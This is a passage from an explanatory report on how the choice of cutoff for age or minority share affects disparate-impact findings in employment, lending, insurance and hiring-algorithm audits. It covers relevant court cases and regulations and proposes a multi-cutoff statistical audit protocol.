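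The surface is also less continuous than it appears. The researchers labelled a ZIP code as minority if fewer than 50% of its residents were non-Hispanic white, then fitted the surface to those labels rather than to each ZIP code's minority share. π is therefore the probability that a location falls on the minority side of the 50% line. ZIP codes on the same side of that line have the same label, so their values of π can differ only because of their neighbours' labels. Across the ZIP codes in the sample, the best estimate of π ranged only from 0.5 to 0.73.

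## Do the law and regulators look inside a protected group?

The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) applies a cutoff to a continuous attribute by protecting workers who are at least 40. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an employer's oldest workers can bring a disparate-impact claim, which requires no proof of intent, when a policy harms them but treats workers aged 40 and over as a whole no worse than younger staff.

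### Why one court looked inside the over-40 group

Pittsburgh Glass Works, a maker of car windows, dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009. It gave managers broad discretion over whom to dismiss and no written guidelines. Several dismissed workers, all over 50, sued. The company answered that the dismissals had favoured its employees over 40 as a class.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. An employer has 100 workers under 40, 100 in their forties and 100 aged 50 or over. It lays off 10 of the youngest group, 2 of the middle group and 18 of the oldest. The layoff rate is 10% both for workers under 40 and for those 40 or over. With the cutoff at 50, the rate is 18% for the older workers and 6% for the younger ones. The cutoff at 40 hides this gap because it averages the low rate for workers in their forties with the high rate for those 50 or over.

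In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, allowed the claim to proceed. It explained that the ADEA forbids harming an employee "because of such individual's age", and that a separate section limits this protection to people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court had already relied on that wording in *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996), in which a 56-year-old alleged deliberate discrimination. His replacement was also in the protected age group, but the Supreme Court called this irrelevant as long as he had lost out because of his age. The Third Circuit applied the same reading to disparate impact, writing that the 40 line "does not convert age into a binary trait".

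On this reading, the statute's age cutoff determines who may sue but doesn't require statisticians to divide the workforce at that age. The judges also pointed out that requiring an over-40 comparison would fail the oldest workers most often. The older the people a policy harms, the more unharmed colleagues the comparison adds to their group, which dilutes the measured harm.

### Why other courts refused

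Appeals courts for three other regions had rejected such claims. In *Lowe v. Commack Union Free School District* (1989), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, feared that any plaintiff could define a subgroup that started at their own age, so an 85-year-old could sue over the hiring of people in their late seventies. The Sixth Circuit followed *Lowe* in an unpublished opinion.

The Eighth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1999) gave different reasons, which did not include the prospect of more lawsuits. The aircraft maker had laid off 13.7% of its employees aged 55 or over and 5.4% of the rest, but the evidence showed no harm to the over-40s as a whole. The court objected that a company could be liable even if its layoffs had strongly favoured the over-40s, and that no employer could achieve parity among a "virtually infinite" number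 of age groups. Trying might force managers to consider age, which the ADEA forbids. The court added that salary, seniority and retirement eligibility are distinct from age, even though they rise with it.

The Third Circuit replied that the ADEA does not require parity. Workers must identify the specific practice that caused a significant disparity. Even if that practice disadvantaged the oldest staff, the employer can still win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as merit.

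*McDonnell Douglas* also shows how the choice of statistic can make a disparity look smaller. When the judges considered a claim of deliberate discrimination, they gave weight to the older workers' share of the workforce, which had fallen only from 14.7% to 13.6%, a difference they called insignificant. But the layoffs removed 13.7% of older workers and 5.4% of everyone else, so older workers were two and a half times as likely to lose their jobs. These rates produce only a small drop in the older workers' share because about 93% of all employees stayed.

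The federal appeals courts still appear to be split. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, reads *O'Brien v. Caterpillar Inc* (2018) as bringing the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, into agreement with *Karlo*. The workers in *O'Brien* still lost, because although the court found that a plan to wind up a benefits programme had a disparate impact on older workers, it accepted the company's reasons for the plan. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered hospital job cuts in *Allen v. City of New York* (2025), where 43 of the 45 eliminated posts belonged to people over 40. The former employees had dropped their federal claims on appeal, and their parallel state claim failed because they had not identified the practice responsible, so the court did not need to revisit *Lowe*.

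### Choosing the age breaks

*Karlo* allows subgroup claims but leaves open which subgroups can be used. The workers' statistician, Michael Campion, examined five age groups. *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases* (McAllister, 2019) reports that he found little evidence of harm to the over-40s as a whole but substantial evidence at cutoffs of 45, 50 and 55. There were too few employees over 60 to show an effect.

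The company's expert called for a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. At the resulting level of 1%, none of Campion's results was significant. Campion answered that he had chosen regular age steps in advance, and that finding significance at nearly every step was like repeating a study on different samples. The trial judge called his work "data-snooping" and excluded it. The Third Circuit sent the question back to the trial court because a missing correction may weaken evidence without making it inadmissible.

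Both experts overstated their case. Campion's groups overlap, since everyone over 55 is also over 50 and over 45, so similar results across them are much weaker evidence than similar results across separate samples. The overlap also makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary, because tests on overlapping groups tend to produce false alarms together.

McAllister proposes that judges accept only age groups that start at preset five-year steps, such as 50 and over or 55 and over. He warns that an impact on workers aged 49 and over might disappear when the group starts at 50, because one dismissed employee was 49. The EEOC, which supported the workers in *Karlo*, argued for allowing almost any minimum age.

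The Third Circuit did rule out groups with an upper limit, such as workers aged 50 to 55. The Supreme Court has held that the ADEA protects the relatively old against the relatively young, so a policy that spares the oldest employees undermines a claim that age caused the harm. McAllister describes an analysis that kept age continuous and found moderately strong evidence of discrimination only at ages 54 to 55. Under *Karlo*, a disparity limited to those ages would probably not support a claim.

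### A fair total and an unfair step

The Third Circuit relied heavily on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about race. A state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test, then chose among those who passed. Black candidates passed at about 68% of the white rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the agency later promoted a larger proportion of the Black candidates than of the white ones.

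| Candidates | Took the test | Passed | Promoted | Promoted, as a share of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48 | 26 (54%) | 11 (23%) | 42% |
| White | 259 | 206 (80%) | 35 (14%) | 17% |

The agency made these promotions more than a year after Black employees who had failed the test sued, and about a month before trial. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, rejected the agency's argument that the favourable "bottom line" was a complete defence. Title VII, the federal job-discrimination law, protects each employee, and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. The agency could still win by proving that the test measured skills the job required.

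Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that the law protects individuals but said that disparate impact is a method of proof based on groups. He argued that employees who rely on group figures for one step cannot stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process. The majority's view became law, so an employer can pass an audit that checks only final outcomes and still be liable under *Teal*.

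### From age to race and neighbourhood

*Teal* helps the argument against averaging out harm within a group. If an insurer overcharges areas that are 95% minority and undercharges areas that are 55% minority, the discount does not help the people who pay too much. But the decision does not establish that a disparity within a racial group is enough to prove disparate impact. The employees in *Teal* showed that the test harmed Black candidates as a whole, and that harm was offset by a later step, not by other people's results on the same test.

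*Karlo* is harder to apply to race because the Third Circuit distinguished age from race, which courts usually treat as a set of categories. The judges reasoned that if the employees in *Teal* had left some Black candidates out of their figures, nobody could have told whether the test harmed people because of race. Leaving workers in their forties out of the older group does not create that problem, because the comparison still concerns age.

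An area's minority share is continuous, like age, so comparing areas above and below 80% still helps show whether prices rise with that share. But minority share is only evidence about how a company treats people of different races, whereas a worker's age is itself the protected trait.

The objection to age groups with an upper limit does not apply to race, because the ADEA protects only the older people in a comparison, while Title VII protects people of every race. *Karlo*'s reasoning would therefore not prevent a claimant from examining areas between 50% and 75% minority.

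McAllister also draws on "sex-plus" cases. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), an employer refused to hire women with preschool children but accepted men who had them. Women made up 75 to 80% of those hired for the job, but that did not excuse the rule. Courts in these cases usually compare the disadvantaged women with men who share the extra characteristic. By analogy, an auditor could compare high-income minority areas with high-income white areas, which might reveal a disparity that an average over all incomes hides.

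### Census tracts in lending

Regulators face the same problem with neighbourhoods when they look for redlining, where a lender avoids an area because of its residents' race. The federal banking agencies' Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures of 2009 direct examiners to compare areas with relatively high and low concentrations of minority residents. That wording leaves the cutoff to the examiners' judgement, and the procedures do not require them to repeat the comparison at several cutoffs.

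Analysts usually draw the line at 50%, which defines a "majority-minority" tract. Some add a "high-minority" category above 80%. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied both thresholds to the African American share of residents in its 2020 complaint against Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage company. Both also match the bands in which federal agencies have long published mortgage data: under 10% minority, 10–19%, 20–49%, 50–79% and 80–100%. Analysts probably use these thresholds more because they are convenient than because of any evidence that lenders change their behaviour at those points.

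The second line can matter a great deal. Suppose a lender receives 14% of its applications from tracts that are 50–79% minority and 1% from tracts that are at least 80% minority, while its competitors receive 14% and 6%. Across all majority-minority tracts, the lender's share is 15% and its competitors' is 20%, so the lender is at three-quarters of their level. In tracts that are at least 80% minority, it is at one-sixth of their level.

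The definition of the group can also change. In its 2023 case against City National Bank in Los Angeles, the Justice Department counted neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic. This count excludes mostly Asian tracts, which are majority-minority under the broader definition. Redlining cases also draw on evidence about branches, advertising and loan officers, so the choice of cutoff rarely decides a case by itself.

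### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and several other characteristics. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft testing rule for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from first name, surname and address, then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white ones. They would have to investigate further if a statistically significant difference reached 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in the price per $1,000 of coverage. The state's separate rule on how insurers govern their models sets no numerical tolerance.

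Colorado's draft is unusually clear about what counts as a small gap, but its test still compares group averages. If an insurer overcharged one-fifth of its Black customers by 20% and charged the rest the same as white customers, the average difference would be 4%, below the level that triggers further tests.

New York's Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. It expects insurers to check whether their models have disproportionate adverse effects on protected classes. Insurers may use data they already hold or can reasonably infer. The department suggests several measures, including ratios of approval rates, differences in averages and significance tests, but sets no pass mark. Insurers that find a disproportionate effect must look for a legitimate reason and for a less discriminatory alternative. Neither state's approach requires insurers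 to look for differences within each racial group.

### Federal enforcement in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, but much of the underlying law remains. An April 2025 executive order made such enforcement a low priority.

The change goes furthest in lending. A rule in effect since July 21, 2026 removes the "effects test" from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In the CFPB's view, the Act does not cover neutral practices that merely have unequal results. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the rule, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer-law group. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports a second challenge by a civil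 rights organisation. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact discrimination cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race.

Lenders remain liable for deliberate discrimination, including using a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. Deliberate redlining is therefore still unlawful, and tract comparisons can still be evidence of it.

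Disparate-impact claims have firmer support in housing law, because the Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, accordingly advised lenders in April 2026 not to abandon disparate-impact testing. Mortgage lenders are subject to both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the CFPB's rule gives them less relief than it gives car lenders or credit card issuers.

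In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the ADEA in 2005. The Justice Department's opinion against the hiring guidelines and the EEOC's move to withdraw them change what the federal government pursues, but workers and states can still sue. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, reported that 14 state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment.

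### The case for a fixed line

Companies have good reasons to want one official cutoff. They need to know before they act which comparison a court or regulator will make. K&L Gates' *Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees* (2017), written for employers, warned that *Karlo* would make it harder to define the groups for checking a planned layoff. A single cutoff also lets a regulator compare companies, which ProPublica's different cutoffs for Illinois and Texas did not allow. It also prevents plaintiffs and companies from choosing whichever cutoff best supports their case.

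But a company that knows the threshold can match the averages on either side of it and still leave large differences within each group. If every regulator used 50%, companies could be compared with one another, but the measure would miss the same disparities in all of them.

A legislature could use one cutoff to decide who has broken the law and still require audits to report results at other cutoffs, or the full curve. Federal agencies once made a similar distinction between enforcement and liability. Under the hiring guidelines discussed in *Teal*, they usually declined to act against a single step in a selection process if the whole process showed no adverse impact. They described this as a choice about enforcement, not a statement of the law, and rejected candidates could still sue.

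Firms may still resist reporting more, because plaintiffs could use a disparity found at an extra cutoff as evidence against them. The Eighth Circuit's worry applies here too, since managers who see results for every age group may adjust individual decisions to improve the figures. A legislature could reduce firms' legal risk by limiting how plaintiffs may use the extra results, but people harmed by a real disparity would then find it harder to prove.

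## How should an audit check whether its verdict depends on the cutoff?

An audit that reports results at more than one cutoff can follow the five steps below. The example is the hypothetical insurer whose surcharges alternate between 0 and 60 dollars across four bands of minority share. It sells in 1,000 areas, whose minority shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Excess premiums have a standard deviation of about 50 dollars within each group, and the tolerance is 25 dollars.

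### Step 1: Write the plan before looking at prices

The auditor names a main cutoff and justifies it without reference to the results. Using a cutoff from a statute or earlier audits makes companies comparable, and using the median gives the most precise estimate of the gap. The plan also lists the other cutoffs, the permitted factors and the tolerance. Cutoffs at minority shares of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% work well if areas are spread evenly across that range. If few areas have high minority shares, it is better to choose cutoffs that put 10%, 20% and so on of the areas in the upper group.

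The plan should also say how many areas the audit needs. Huang and Hooker give a formula for this in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. For an 80% chance that an insurer within the tolerance gets a pass, it becomes:

n ≥ n₀ × s² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (tolerance − true gap)²

Here s is the standard error of the gap in a pilot sample of n₀ areas. If the true gap is 10 dollars, an audit of the example insurer needs about 275 areas with a median cutoff, but about 765 with a cutoff that puts only a tenth of areas in the upper group. An auditor with 500 areas should therefore leave the second cutoff out of the plan or expect an unclear result from it.

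### Step 2: Draw the average-outcome curve

The auditor plots the average excess premium against minority share, with marks along the axis to show where the areas lie. The margin of error must cover the whole curve at once. If an auditor splits the areas into 20 bands and gives each an ordinary 95% interval, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval will miss its band's true average.

Resampling solves this problem by giving a wider margin. A program draws areas at random from the data, with repeats, and redraws the curve. After a few thousand rounds, the auditor widens the margin until it contains 95% of the redrawn curves in full. For 20 bands of 50 areas, the margin grows from about 14 dollars to about 21. Since a wide bandwidth can flatten a real disparity, the auditor should draw the curve with at least two bandwidths.

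### Step 3: Run the sweep

At each planned cutoff, the auditor reports the gap, its interval and the size of both groups. The table shows the results the auditor would get for the example insurer if the sample matched the true averages. These results are symmetrical around 50%.

| Cutoff | Areas in smaller and larger group | Gap (dollars) | 95% interval (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 100 and 900 | 33 | 23 to 44 |
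| 20% or 80% | 200 and 800 | 38 | 30 to 45 |
| 30% or 70% | 300 and 700 | 29 | 22 to 35 |
| 40% or 60% | 400 and 600 | 13 | 6 to 19 |
| 50% | 500 and 500 | 0 | −6 to 6 |

Group sizes help a reader tell whether the gap is small or the test is too weak to detect a larger one. The interval at the 50% cutoff is narrow, which is good evidence that the two halves pay the same on average. If the gap were zero but the interval ran from −60 to 60 dollars, there would be no evidence that they pay the same.

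### Step 4: Test for a trend on each side of the main cutoff

The auditor fits one straight line to the areas below the main cutoff and another to those above it. For the example insurer, both lines rise by about $1.80 per percentage point, with a standard error of about $0.15. A yes-or-no indicator based on the 50% cutoff shows neither trend.

To compare a slope with the tolerance, the auditor can convert the slope to a difference in dollars. Each side of the 50% line is 50 points wide, so the midpoints of its lower and upper halves are 25 points apart. A slope of 1.80 dollars per point implies a difference of 45 dollars between those halves.

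A straight line can still miss a surcharge that applies only in the middle of one side of the cutoff, such as between 65% and 85%. The curve from step 2 will show it if the bandwidth is narrow enough.

### Step 5: Give one joint verdict

Progressive passed at five of the nine cutoffs in the Californian sweep and failed at four. One reliable failure is enough to reject parity on the minority share, because that requires parity at every cutoff. But a chance failure is more likely with nine tests than with one, so the auditor has to check that at least one of the failures is reliable.

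The simplest check is the Bonferroni correction, which can be applied by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. The smallest of the nine p-values that Ritov and colleagues reported was below 0.001, at the 50% cutoff. Multiplying it by nine gives a value below 0.009, so the nine tests together reject the hypothesis that Progressive's prices had no relation to minority share among ZIP codes of equal risk.

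The result at 40% also remains significant after the correction, which raises its p-value from 0.002 to 0.018. The p-values at 60% and 90% rise to 0.090 and 0.081, so neither failure is convincing alone. The correction accounts only for the number of tests. If the original p-values are too low because insurers price neighbouring ZIP codes together, multiplying them by nine does not fix that.

#### Shuffling the minority shares

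As with the overlapping age groups in *Karlo*, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here. If areas are spread evenly and price has no relation to minority share, the z values at 40% and 50% have a correlation of 0.82. A permutation test takes this overlap into account:

1. Sort the areas into narrow bands of predicted risk.
2. At each cutoff, compare prices above and below the line within each risk band, average the differences and divide by the standard error. Keep the largest value from the whole sweep, ignoring its sign.
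3. Shuffle the minority shares among the areas in each risk band, without moving the prices. Repeat the sweep and record its largest value.
4. Do this 9,999 times. The p-value is the number of shuffles that match or beat the real result, plus one, divided by 10,000.

If price does not depend on minority share at equal risk, the real data should look like another shuffle. If 19 shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 0.002.

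Dividing each gap by its standard error stops extreme cutoffs, where small groups produce erratic gaps, from dominating the test. Shuffling within risk bands preserves the relationship between risk and minority share, so higher prices that follow higher risk do not count against the insurer. The bands must be narrow, because the riskiest areas in a wide band may also have the largest minority shares. Areas that an insurer prices together should move together in the shuffle, or the test will underestimate the gaps that chance can produce.

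With nine evenly spaced cutoffs and a large sample, the largest z has to reach about 2.65 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, compared with 2.77 with a Bonferroni correction and 1.96 for a single test.

#### What counts as a pass

Both joint tests look for a difference, and a small sample may be too little data to detect one. Huang and Hooker therefore use equivalence testing, which Schuirmann introduced in 1987 to show that two versions of a drug are interchangeable. The starting assumption is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company passes only if the data contradict that assumption.

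The auditor calculates a 90% interval for the gap. The company passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses a limit of the tolerance, the verdict is "insufficient information". The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the tolerance.

| Gap and standard error (dollars) | 90% interval (dollars) | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test with a 25-dollar tolerance |
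|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 3 to 17 | Difference found | Pass |
| 10 and 12 | −10 to 30 | No difference found | Insufficient information |
| 40 and 6 | 30 to 50 | Difference found | Fail |

The method extends to a whole sweep. The planned comparisons are the gaps at every cutoff, the two trends in dollars, and the distance between each band of the curve and the overall average. The bands are necessary because a surcharge in the middle of the scale can slip through a sweep. The joint verdict is then:

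- **Fail** if the interval for at least one comparison lies wholly outside the tolerance, even after the auditor widens it to allow for the number of comparisons.
- **Pass** if the ordinary 90% interval for every comparison lies inside the tolerance.
- **Insufficient information** in all other cases.

Only the rule for failing needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because extra comparisons make a chance failure more likely and a pass harder to get.

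The audit of the example insurer makes 21 comparisons, one for each of the nine cutoffs, two trends and ten bands. With a Bonferroni correction, the widened interval for each trend runs from 33 to 57 dollars, entirely outside the tolerance. The insurer fails, although it would easily have passed an equivalence test at the 50% cutoff alone.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied equivalence testing to ProPublica's quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, using a 50% cutoff. Average premiums were about 35% higher in the 104 minority ZIP codes than in the other 819 (482 dollars versus 356 dollars), while the state's measure of risk was only about 12% higher.

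For each insurer, they fitted this model:

log(premium) = constant + β × minority indicator + γ × log(risk) + ψ × Chicago indicator + remainder

Prices in minority ZIP codes are e^β times those in comparable white ZIP codes, so a β of 0.10 means prices are about 10.5% higher.

Huang and Hooker's main technical point is that an insurer's software always gives the same driver the same quote, so the remainder consists of pricing rules that the model leaves out, such as surcharges for particular territories. These rules may matter more in minority areas. The usual formula for the standard error treats the remainder as random noise of the same size everywhere, so they instead used a formula called HC3, which lets the remainder vary in size and makes an extra allowance for unusual ZIP codes.

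The HC3 standard error was 31% smaller than the usual one for Trumbull and 78% larger for Economy Preferred. HC3 still assumes that ZIP codes are independent, which is doubtful where an insurer prices neighbouring ZIP codes together.

An insurer passed only if the gap was within $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and the price ratio was between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, with gaps ranging from $34 a year at Garrison to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

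This result depends heavily on the 5% tolerance. Huang and Hooker's full results contradict their statement that no interval comes near the upper limit for the ratio. Judged by the ratio alone, 17 insurers would pass, nine would fail and eight would get "insufficient information". A limit of 1.25 allows an insurer to charge minority areas a quarter more, which is very lenient for a price. The choice of standard error mattered much less because the gaps were large enough to detect with either formula.

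They also tested whether the risk measure is a proxy for minority status by measuring how much its coefficient changed when they added the minority indicator to the model. The usual formula for the standard error of this change treats the models with and without the indicator as independent, although both use the same prices. Correcting this cut the standard error by 92% on average. The number of insurers with a significant change rose from none to all 34, and for 16 of them the change also exceeded 10%.

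This test adds less than it seems to. In this kind of regression, the coefficient on risk must shift whenever the indicator affects price and is correlated with risk, so the test partly repeats the finding that minority areas pay more. Using it also means treating the risk measure as suspect, even though the main test includes that measure as a permitted factor.

Huang and Hooker tried no cutoff other than 50%, so their study does not show whether the 34 verdicts would hold at 30% or 70%. Ritov and colleagues used the minority share itself in their tests of Illinois outside Chicago, and every insurance group failed, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the cutoff. But a different cutoff could change the size of each gap, and so the verdict for insurers near the tolerance.

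Their protocol has the same limitation. It requires auditors to fix every choice in advance, so they cannot pick a convenient cutoff later. But auditors repeat the test within risk levels and regions only after a company fails, so a company that passes at 50% faces no further checks within either group.

### When the outcome also has a cutoff

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. The audits treat sex and race as categories, but many of the tools give each candidate a score, which the audit splits at a cutoff. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median of all candidates. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of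 any group.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how a cutoff at the median can hide a difference between groups. In one of its simulations, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average of 50 but different spreads. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, half of each group scores above the median and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if an employer interviews only candidates who score above 60, it selects about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second, a ratio of 0.20. With a cutoff of 40, the first group has the advantage instead.

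They also examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, using data on 77,460 candidates. The company selected candidates who scored above 50 out of 100. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, which gave 20 cases. In four of these, using the median as the cutoff changed the verdict under the four-fifths rule for at least one group, compared with using the company's cutoff. In three of the four, testing at the median missed a violation that occurred at the company's cutoff.

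One of these disagreements is trivial, because the two ratios were 0.800 and 0.786. Another is substantial, because candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cutoff.

Filippi and colleagues propose two measures: the average impact ratio across all cutoffs, and the fraction of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the group in the last example, the average was 0.83 and the fraction was 65%. Unless the auditor supplies better weights, both measures weight all cutoffs equally, including those no employer would use. Neither measure comes with a margin of error.

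They recommend testing at an employer's cutoff when it is fixed. A hiring score often has a cutoff that decides who gets an interview, and an auditor can find out what it is. Insurance differs because an insurer's prices may not jump at any particular minority share, so the auditor may have no such cutoff to use.

Small groups make the New York figures even less stable. An example in DCWP's rule includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If one of those three had not scored above the median, the group's impact ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.67. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but doesn't require a margin of error for the rest.

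Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, reviewed 116 audits published under the law. They criticised metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools, and noted that the law sets no minimum impact ratio. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

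### Choosing a cutoff to get the desired answer

Someone defending Progressive could report only a cutoff at which it passed, and a critic could report only one at which it failed. Both reports would be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that another cutoff gave the opposite verdict.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call this kind of selective reporting "fairness hacking". They compare it to p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result, although a company usually hopes for a nonsignificant one.

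In one simulation, 100 imaginary people each had 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm was equally accurate for everyone. By chance, the algorithm still appeared biased on some attributes but not on others. Anyone who could choose which attributes to report could therefore argue that the algorithm was biased or that it wasn't.

If we know how many cutoffs the critic tried, we can use the Bonferroni correction to check whether the critic's result is still statistically significant. No similar correction works for the company's claim, because a pass at one cutoff chosen from nine is no evidence about the other eight.

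Corrections can also hide a disparity. In health survey data with 134 yes-or-no attributes, Meding and Hagendorff found a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points on one fairness measure, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes, the interval included zero. A company could get a similar result by adding hundreds of unnecessary cutoffs to a sweep. Under Bonferroni, 999 cutoffs raise the required z from 2.77 to about 4.06. Fixing the list of cutoffs in advance prevents this, and the permutation test makes it less effective.

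In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) recommend reporting the results of every reasonable combination of choices, an approach from psychology called multiverse analysis. They trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in which part of the population they covered, whether they left out small racial groups, and whether they compared each racial group separately or merged everyone who was not white. For 94.5% of the models, a fairness score that runs from 0 to 1 varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations of the same model.

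That figure probably overstates how much reasonable choices matter. When Simson and colleagues kept racial groups separate, the score was the largest difference between any two groups. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could push the score close to 1. But the researchers also found that merging groups, which many audits do without comment, could consistently hide unequal treatment of minorities.

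A cutoff sweep is a multiverse analysis that varies only one choice. An auditor could also vary the measure of risk, the width of the risk bands or the tolerance. As with cutoffs, the auditor should list these variations in the plan in advance and include all of them in the report.

### Will enough cutoffs make any system fail?

The objection is partly right if the audit makes no correction. If an audit tests nine cutoffs separately, an insurer whose prices have no relation to minority share would fail at least one test more than a fifth of the time. A joint test keeps this risk at 5%, however many cutoffs it covers.

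Adding cutoffs also raises the gap needed for significance only modestly, because each new cutoff mostly repeats the information from its neighbours. At a median cutoff, the example insurer's gap would have to be about 6 dollars to be significant in a single test, and about 8 dollars in a permutation test with nine cutoffs. With 81 cutoffs, one at every percentage point from 10% to 90%, it would have to be about 9 dollars.

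Equivalence testing also keeps tiny gaps from counting as failures in large samples, because it allows any gap within the tolerance. More data therefore makes it easier for an insurer with small gaps to show that they are small.

The objection is strongest for an insurer with a moderate, steady trend. If the minority share is normally distributed, a true gap of 22 dollars at the median becomes about 27 dollars at the 90th percentile. With enough data and a tolerance of 25 dollars at every cutoff, this insurer would pass an audit at the median and fail a sweep. The extra 5 dollars is a real difference in price. A regulator who finds this too strict could allow a larger gap when one group is small, but that would give less protection to areas where nearly everyone belongs to a minority.
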